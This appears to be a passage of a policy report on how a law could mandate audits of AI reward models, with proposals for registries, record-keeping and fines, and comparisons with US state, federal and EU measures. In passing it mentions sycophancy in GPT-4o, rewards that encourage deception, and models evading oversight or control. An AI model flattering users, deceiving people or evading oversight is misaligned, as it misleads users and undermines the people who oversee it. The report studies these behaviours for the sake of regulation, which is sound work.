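| Public summary | Few exposed | Low if dangerous details are held back | Anyone can see who filed and compare results, but not check the work |
| Full report to the regulator | Nearly all exposed to one agency | Low unless the files leak | Depends on the agency's competence |
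| Vetted researchers | Many exposed to a small group | Moderate, since more people know the details | Independent experts can check both the auditor and the regulator |

A law should require all three. If a legislature will accept only two, it should keep the summary and the full report. The regulator can't do its job without the full report, and the summary at least lets outsiders question a published number.

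### What the regulator needs

The Comptroller found that New York's department didn't routinely monitor whether employers had renewed their audits or identify when the audits were done. A fairly simple fix would be a public registry that lists every covered developer, each model it has released, the date the audit report is due and the date it arrived. Anyone could then see that a report was late without filing a complaint.

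The report should be due before the model is released. If the auditor is late through no fault of the developer, the release should go ahead, since a delay could hold up a security fix. Each report should have a version number and a permanent address, so that a new report can't overwrite an old one.

Developers should also have to preserve every audited reward signal, with its training logs, for perhaps five years. For an AI grader, they would have to keep the underlying language model as well as the instructions. A reward model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, so twenty versions would need 16 terabytes. Storing that much data costs almost nothing compared with training a frontier model.

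With preserved versions, the regulator can repeat an audit. Suppose eight developers each have four full audits a year, and the regulator repeats a random quarter of the 32. If all four of one developer's reports were false, the chance of the regulator repeating at least one would be about 68% ($1 - 0.75^4$). The regulator would need staff or contractors who can repeat audits, and the law should fund them from the start. Mayuga's department received no money for the novel technical law it was given.

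A new law should explicitly let the regulator investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues read New York City's Local Law 144 as giving the city no such power, while the Comptroller concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. The new law should also provide a way to report violations, mainly for auditors and developers' own engineers, because they, unlike users, can see the reward signals.

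### After a bad result

A law on reward models, unlike Local Law 144, should set a deadline, perhaps 60 days after a bad result, for the developer to correct the effect or publicly explain why it is intended or harmless. The auditor would test any correction on new matched pairs and check related attributes for side effects.

Explaining an attribute effect has to be an acceptable response, because many of these effects aren't faults. Some developers will try to explain everything away, so the regulator should be able to reject an explanation that contradicts the measurements or the developer's earlier declaration. It should not be able to reject an explanation merely because officials dislike it, since they could then use the process to push a model's politics in their preferred direction.

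A missed deadline should lead directly to a fine, since the extra inspections in Gujarat probably failed because penalties were too many steps away.

New York's fines are too small to copy. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $547,500 in about half an hour. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting, so nobody can be sure how large the fine for breaking it would be.

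To deter a company that considers only money, a fine $F$ has to satisfy

$$F > \frac{G}{p}$$

where $G$ is what the company gains from the violation and $p$ is the chance that it gets caught and fined. Suppose a developer could avoid a $20 million launch delay by altering its training logs, with a 25% chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $80 million. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, a fine of 1% of revenue, or $100 million, would be enough. A missing report is different because the registry makes it obvious. With $p$ close to 1, a daily fine slightly above what the developer gains from each day's delay should work.

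The law should therefore set a daily fine for late reports and responses, and a much larger fine, based on revenue, for false records. It shouldn't fine developers for a bad audit result, since that would give them the same reason to hide it that New York's employers had.

An executive should also have to sign each filing and be personally liable for knowingly false statements. In January 2026 New York City sued the delivery company Motoclick and its chief executive together, and Levine said the city wanted a judgment against the executive even if the company had no money. A frontier developer may instead have so much money that it treats a fine as a business expense, but an executive who is personally liable is less likely to do that.

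## Comparing a mandate with existing laws and alternatives

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor won't have to test reward models, so a separate law on them could still be needed. The audit provisions in the main US frontier AI laws and bills don't mention reward models, and neither does the EU's AI Act.

Most of these measures have auditors check whether a developer keeps its own promises. Suppose a developer's published safety framework commits it to testing for flattery before each launch. An auditor checking compliance would check whether the developer ran the test. A more ambitious auditor might judge whether the test was any good. Neither would have to measure how much the reward model favors flattery, so a developer that kept its promises could pass even if the effect was large.

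| Measure | Status | What an outsider examines | Would it reach a reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits from 2028 | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks | Only if the developer's framework covers rewards |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | In force in California; from January 2027 in New York | Nothing, since neither requires a yearly audit | No |
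| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards due by 2028, auditor registry by 2029 | Internal controls, but only if a developer has an audit | Not as written |
| Connecticut's pilot | From July 2027 | Compliance with state AI and privacy law | Probably not |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | In committee | Whether safeguards against catastrophe are followed and adequate | Possibly, where a reward affects catastrophic risk |
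| White House commitments | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026 | Left to the companies | Only if a company agrees |
| EU AI Act | In force | Documents, when regulators ask for them | A description of training, but no test |

### State laws

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly audit of compliance with one section, which requires a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without human oversight, or a model evading control. Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor a penalty for dialect would meet this definition. Harm from conversations about suicide, over which families have sued OpenAI, would also fall outside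 the definition because it happens to one person at a time.

The Illinois definition of a frontier model mentions reinforcement learning only to count its computing power toward the size threshold. The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, so this access includes a reward model only if checking the framework requires one. That could happen because frameworks must cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight inside the company, and a developer might promise to check whether its rewards encourage deception. The auditor could then ask for evidence that it had done so.

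Cities in Illinois probably couldn't require reward model audits themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act overrides local AI regulation, so Chicago could not write its own audit law, as New York City did.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act follow much the same template as Illinois but don't require a yearly outside audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. They rely mostly on developers' own assessments and disclosures, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A New York Assembly bill (published on the New York State Senate's website) would add outside verification, but again only of whether a developer follows its own framework.

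California has also started to regulate auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. Under the enacted version of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a covered audit is voluntary and assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. An earlier version, summarized by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, defined a covered audit as an audit or assessment of the AI system or model itself. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes the result as a system for evaluating AI models, which is broader than the final text of SB 813.

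SB 813 could still be useful to drafters of a reward model law. By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organizations, and it must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies. Applicants for designation must propose benchmarks and methods, which could include matched-pair tests. A later law could then require those tests.

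AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors and bars unregistered auditors from doing covered audits starting in 2029. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. Early versions described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, while the enacted version forbids this only during the audit.

Connecticut's pilot lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The auditing firm BABL AI gives the start date as July 2027. Without a state standard for rewards, the verifiers would have nothing to check a reward model against. Weil notes that certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it, so the pilot may at least show how judges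 treat an outside verifier's work. Virginia is at an earlier stage and has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

### The federal bill and the White House commitments

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, goes further than any of the state laws. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as referred to House committees in July 2026. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of it in September. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

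The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of examination. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois, but federal rules would set the frameworks' minimum contents. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, meaning good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

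The verifier's job comes closest to covering reward models. The verifier would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and if it suspected that training was rewarding deception, it could presumably ask to see the rewards. But the bill defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as Illinois, so that definition still excludes ordinary flattery, stereotypes and dialect.

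The bill would also not cover many changes in training. A "substantial modification" triggers a new public report and lets the government order an extra assessment, but the bill defines the term as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up clicks to GPT-4o's training, it changed the rewards but not the deployment, so a similar update probably wouldn't qualify.

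The bill matters more immediately to state drafters because it would override some state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from creating new duties concerning "frontier AI catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and independent verification," or incident reporting. If "catastrophic-risk" limits the whole list, a state could still require audits for flattery and dialect. If it limits only "transparency," the bill might block any state audit of a frontier developer. Congress should settle this in the text, because a developer's lawyers would raise it. The bill would not affect state rules on how businesses use AI, so hiring laws such as New York City's would probably survive.

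Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the White House has preferred agreements to regulation, and that the vice president praised this preference when the administration announced an accord with AI companies in September. In December, the six companies that signed it (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also promised internal safety teams by then and minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the promises are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet its commitment on auditors by signing a contract on December 31, even if the audit took place much later.

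### What Europe asks developers to write down

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that requires developers to state what training is meant to achieve. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation that includes "what the model is designed to optimise for," and to give that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the act.

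A regulator could learn from this that a developer trains on user ratings, which none of the US measures would reveal. But a developer can comply with a very general answer. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice gives a sample answer saying that a model is trained on human preferences to align it with human values and make it more useful. That would also have been a fair description of GPT-4o's training. OpenAI knew that it was using thumbs-up clicks but didn't have a test for flattery.

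The AI Office can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or to the source code. This power may not extend to reward models, because it concerns the model on the market and a developer could argue that a reward model it never releases is a separate model. The AI Office could reply that it can't understand the released model without the reward model. That seems technically right, but drafters who want this access should provide for it explicitly.

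### Hiring rules without an audit

Other governments that regulate hiring software have mostly declined to copy New York City's audit. California's Civil Rights Council instead applied existing discrimination law to automated tools, in regulations that took effect in October 2025. An employer doesn't have to test its tool, but if somebody sues, the court can consider whether it did. The court can also consider the quality, scope and date of the testing, the results, and what the employer did about them. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

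Illinois took a similar route with HB 3773, which since 2026 has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. The law also requires employers to notify people when they use AI in these decisions and bars them from using ZIP codes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. It doesn't require an audit.

Colorado came closer with its 2024 AI law, which required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Most businesses using high-risk systems also had to complete yearly impact assessments, though they could do these themselves. Lawmakers first delayed the law to June 2026 and then cut it back, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*.

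California's approach has one clear advantage over New York's. Employers get little credit for an old or narrow test, so they have a reason to use good methods even when regulators haven't specified any. But the approach would work badly for reward models, because it depends on the tool potentially violating someone's legal rights, and no law entitles users to an unflattering answer. Someone who got a worse answer because of their dialect might have a claim in some settings, but they would first have to notice that the answer was worse.

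Like New York's law, these rules put the duty on employers, who never see the rewards used to train the frontier model that a tool is built on.

### Four alternatives to a mandate

A legislature that wanted to do something about reward models without requiring audits would have four main options. The table compares them with the kind of mandate described in the previous sections.

| Option | Faults caught | Cost | Delay | Secrecy | Ease of evasion |
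|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reward audits | Effects of listed attributes, and some that an open-ended search finds | Highest | Small if auditors work during training | Auditors see valuable secrets | Hard, if developers must keep logs and fingerprints |
| Disclosure of reward specifications | Bad instructions and suspicious weights | Lowest | Almost none | Poor if public, good if only a regulator reads them | Easy, through vague wording |
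| Voluntary audits | Whatever the developer lets the auditor look for | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Easiest, since a developer can decline |
| Audits after an incident | Faults that somebody has noticed | Low | None before launch, but the harm comes first | Secrets exposed only occasionally | Moderate, through missing records or disputes over what counts |
| Audits of the trained model alone | Listed behaviors, usually without their causes | Moderate | Often falls just before launch | Few secrets exposed | Moderate, by correcting only the tested behavior |

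Cost is the easiest criterion to exaggerate. The earlier guess was that eight developers would need a total of 32 full audits a year, and that each audit would take five people six weeks. If each person costs $10,000 a week, an audit costs $300,000 and the whole program costs $9.6 million a year. A developer that just met the FRONTIER Act's top-tier spending threshold would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so its four audits would add about 0.04%. The developer's own staff time is not included and might cost more than the auditors, but even so, price is probably not a good reason to oppose the mandate.

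**Disclosing reward specifications** would mean publishing the rubrics, grader instructions and weights used in training, or giving them to a regulator. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution aren't a substitute, because they describe how a model should behave and not what the developer rewards. Disclosure could be informative for a rubric with weights. Anyone who read the weights that Gaebler and colleagues fitted to Gemma's rankings would have seen that they rewarded sycophancy. But a trained reward model has no such rubric to disclose. Even a written instruction can have effects that nobody could predict from reading it. For example, a specification for the "Nerdy" reward would have mentioned playfulness but would not have mentioned goblins.

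Voluntary audits can start sooner. The six companies promised to hire auditors within weeks, whereas Illinois will wait almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits. Voluntary audits can also go deep, as when OpenAI let Apollo Research study intermediate versions of o3. But the developer decides what the auditor may see. HireVue and pymetrics both commissioned audits of their hiring tools that left out questions critics thought important. A company that suspects its reward model has an embarrassing bias can have its auditor examine something else.

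Auditing only after incidents would cost much less. With three incidents a year, the total would be $900,000 instead of $9.6 million, and the auditor would know what to look for. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the government order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. The bill's list of such incidents covers things like stolen weights and loss of control, so the trigger for reward model audits would have to be much broader. An obvious trigger would be a developer withdrawing a model or publicly correcting its behavior, but that would give developers a reason to make corrections quietly.

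GPT-4o's flattery would have triggered such an audit within days, and the goblins might have triggered one after some months, but a dialect penalty might never trigger one. The auditor would also arrive after training had finished and could do little unless the developer had kept the reward model and its logs. So this option still needs a legal duty to keep records, including for models that never cause an incident.

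The strongest alternative to a mandate is an audit of the trained model alone, which measures what users experience. It requires large samples, but generating them is relatively cheap. Detecting a rise in flattery from 1% to 1.2% takes about 43,000 answers from each of two models. At 500 tokens per answer and an assumed $25 per million tokens, the 86,000 answers would cost about $1,100. Repeating this for 12 attributes in ten categories would cost about $130,000, before the cost of judging the answers.

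However, an auditor making that comparison needs the starting model as well as the finished one, and outsiders don't normally have the starting model. The audit also can't reliably trace a behavior to its cause, so a developer could correct the behavior and leave the reward unchanged. These limits may be acceptable to a legislature interested mainly in differences between groups of users, but they matter more if the aim is to keep a faulty reward from shaping the next model too.

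### The case for waiting

In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology and civil rights nonprofit, published two analyses that contain much of the case for caution. One of them, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge and warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. The evidence on reward models supports this. Rewording a prompt can reverse a result, and nobody has established how large an attribute effect must be before it harms users of a frontier model.

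Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce made the same argument more bluntly against AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, which covers public meetings, she told legislators that the bill was "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards and ways to judge auditors. She predicted that a registry without standards would lead to questionable audits and "breed distrust." The Chamber may have an interest in opposing the bill because its members might have to pay for audits later, but the problem she described is real and occurred in New York.

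A bad audit can also be worse than none if people believe it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could ignore the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as one that seems too narrow to change what employers do. The FRONTIER Act would add to this risk in the area it covers, because a licensed verifier that wrongly approved a developer's safeguards could be sued over a resulting catastrophe only for willful misconduct. With reward models, a developer could advertise a clean result on 12 attributes, leading the public to assume there are no other problems.

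The remaining worry is that a law will lock in today's measurements. Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball, two leading advocates of private oversight, favor letting licensed organizations set the technical standards, partly because rules fixed in advance can't keep up with the technology, as Weil explains in his critique of their proposals. Their point counts against putting a formula in a statute, though they aren't arguing for delay. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the same problem as a dilemma, because acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and acting too late can leave society exposed to serious risks.

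Others reply that the methods won't mature unless someone requires the work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described AB 1405 as a way to have reliable auditors ready in case a later law requires audits, and listed the Transparency Coalition and Oakland Privacy among the bill's supporters. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. *Trust but Verify* recommends that governments generate evidence and build means of verification now, so that later policies are better informed.

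The history of access to reward models supports this reply. Lambert asked the leading developers to open their reward models to researchers in 2023, and two years later Christian and colleagues still knew of no major laboratory that had released one. Academics have usefully developed methods on open models, but they can't learn from those models how to audit a combination of private signals in a frontier training run. Waiting for better methods could therefore mean waiting indefinitely.

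New York's experience offers evidence both for and against a mandate. The city's law produced the 116 audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found missing data, artificial test data and excluded groups, and few of those audits would have been public without it. But the city hasn't corrected its formulas, so requiring audits doesn't guarantee that the audits will improve.

The FRONTIER Act has a better mechanism for keeping requirements up to date. Officials would review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year, verifiers would have to explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology, and a verifier whose methods became obsolete would lose its license. A reward model law could copy this by setting the tests in regulations that officials review every year. Results from different years would then be harder to compare, so auditors should run the old and new tests side by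 side for at least one round.

The immaturity of audit methods is a strong argument against pass marks and fines for bad results, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to preserve reward models and training logs, because they can do that before anyone knows the best test. If developers aren't required to keep these records in 2027, an auditor with excellent methods in 2029 may have no way to examine the rewards used to train models that are still in use.
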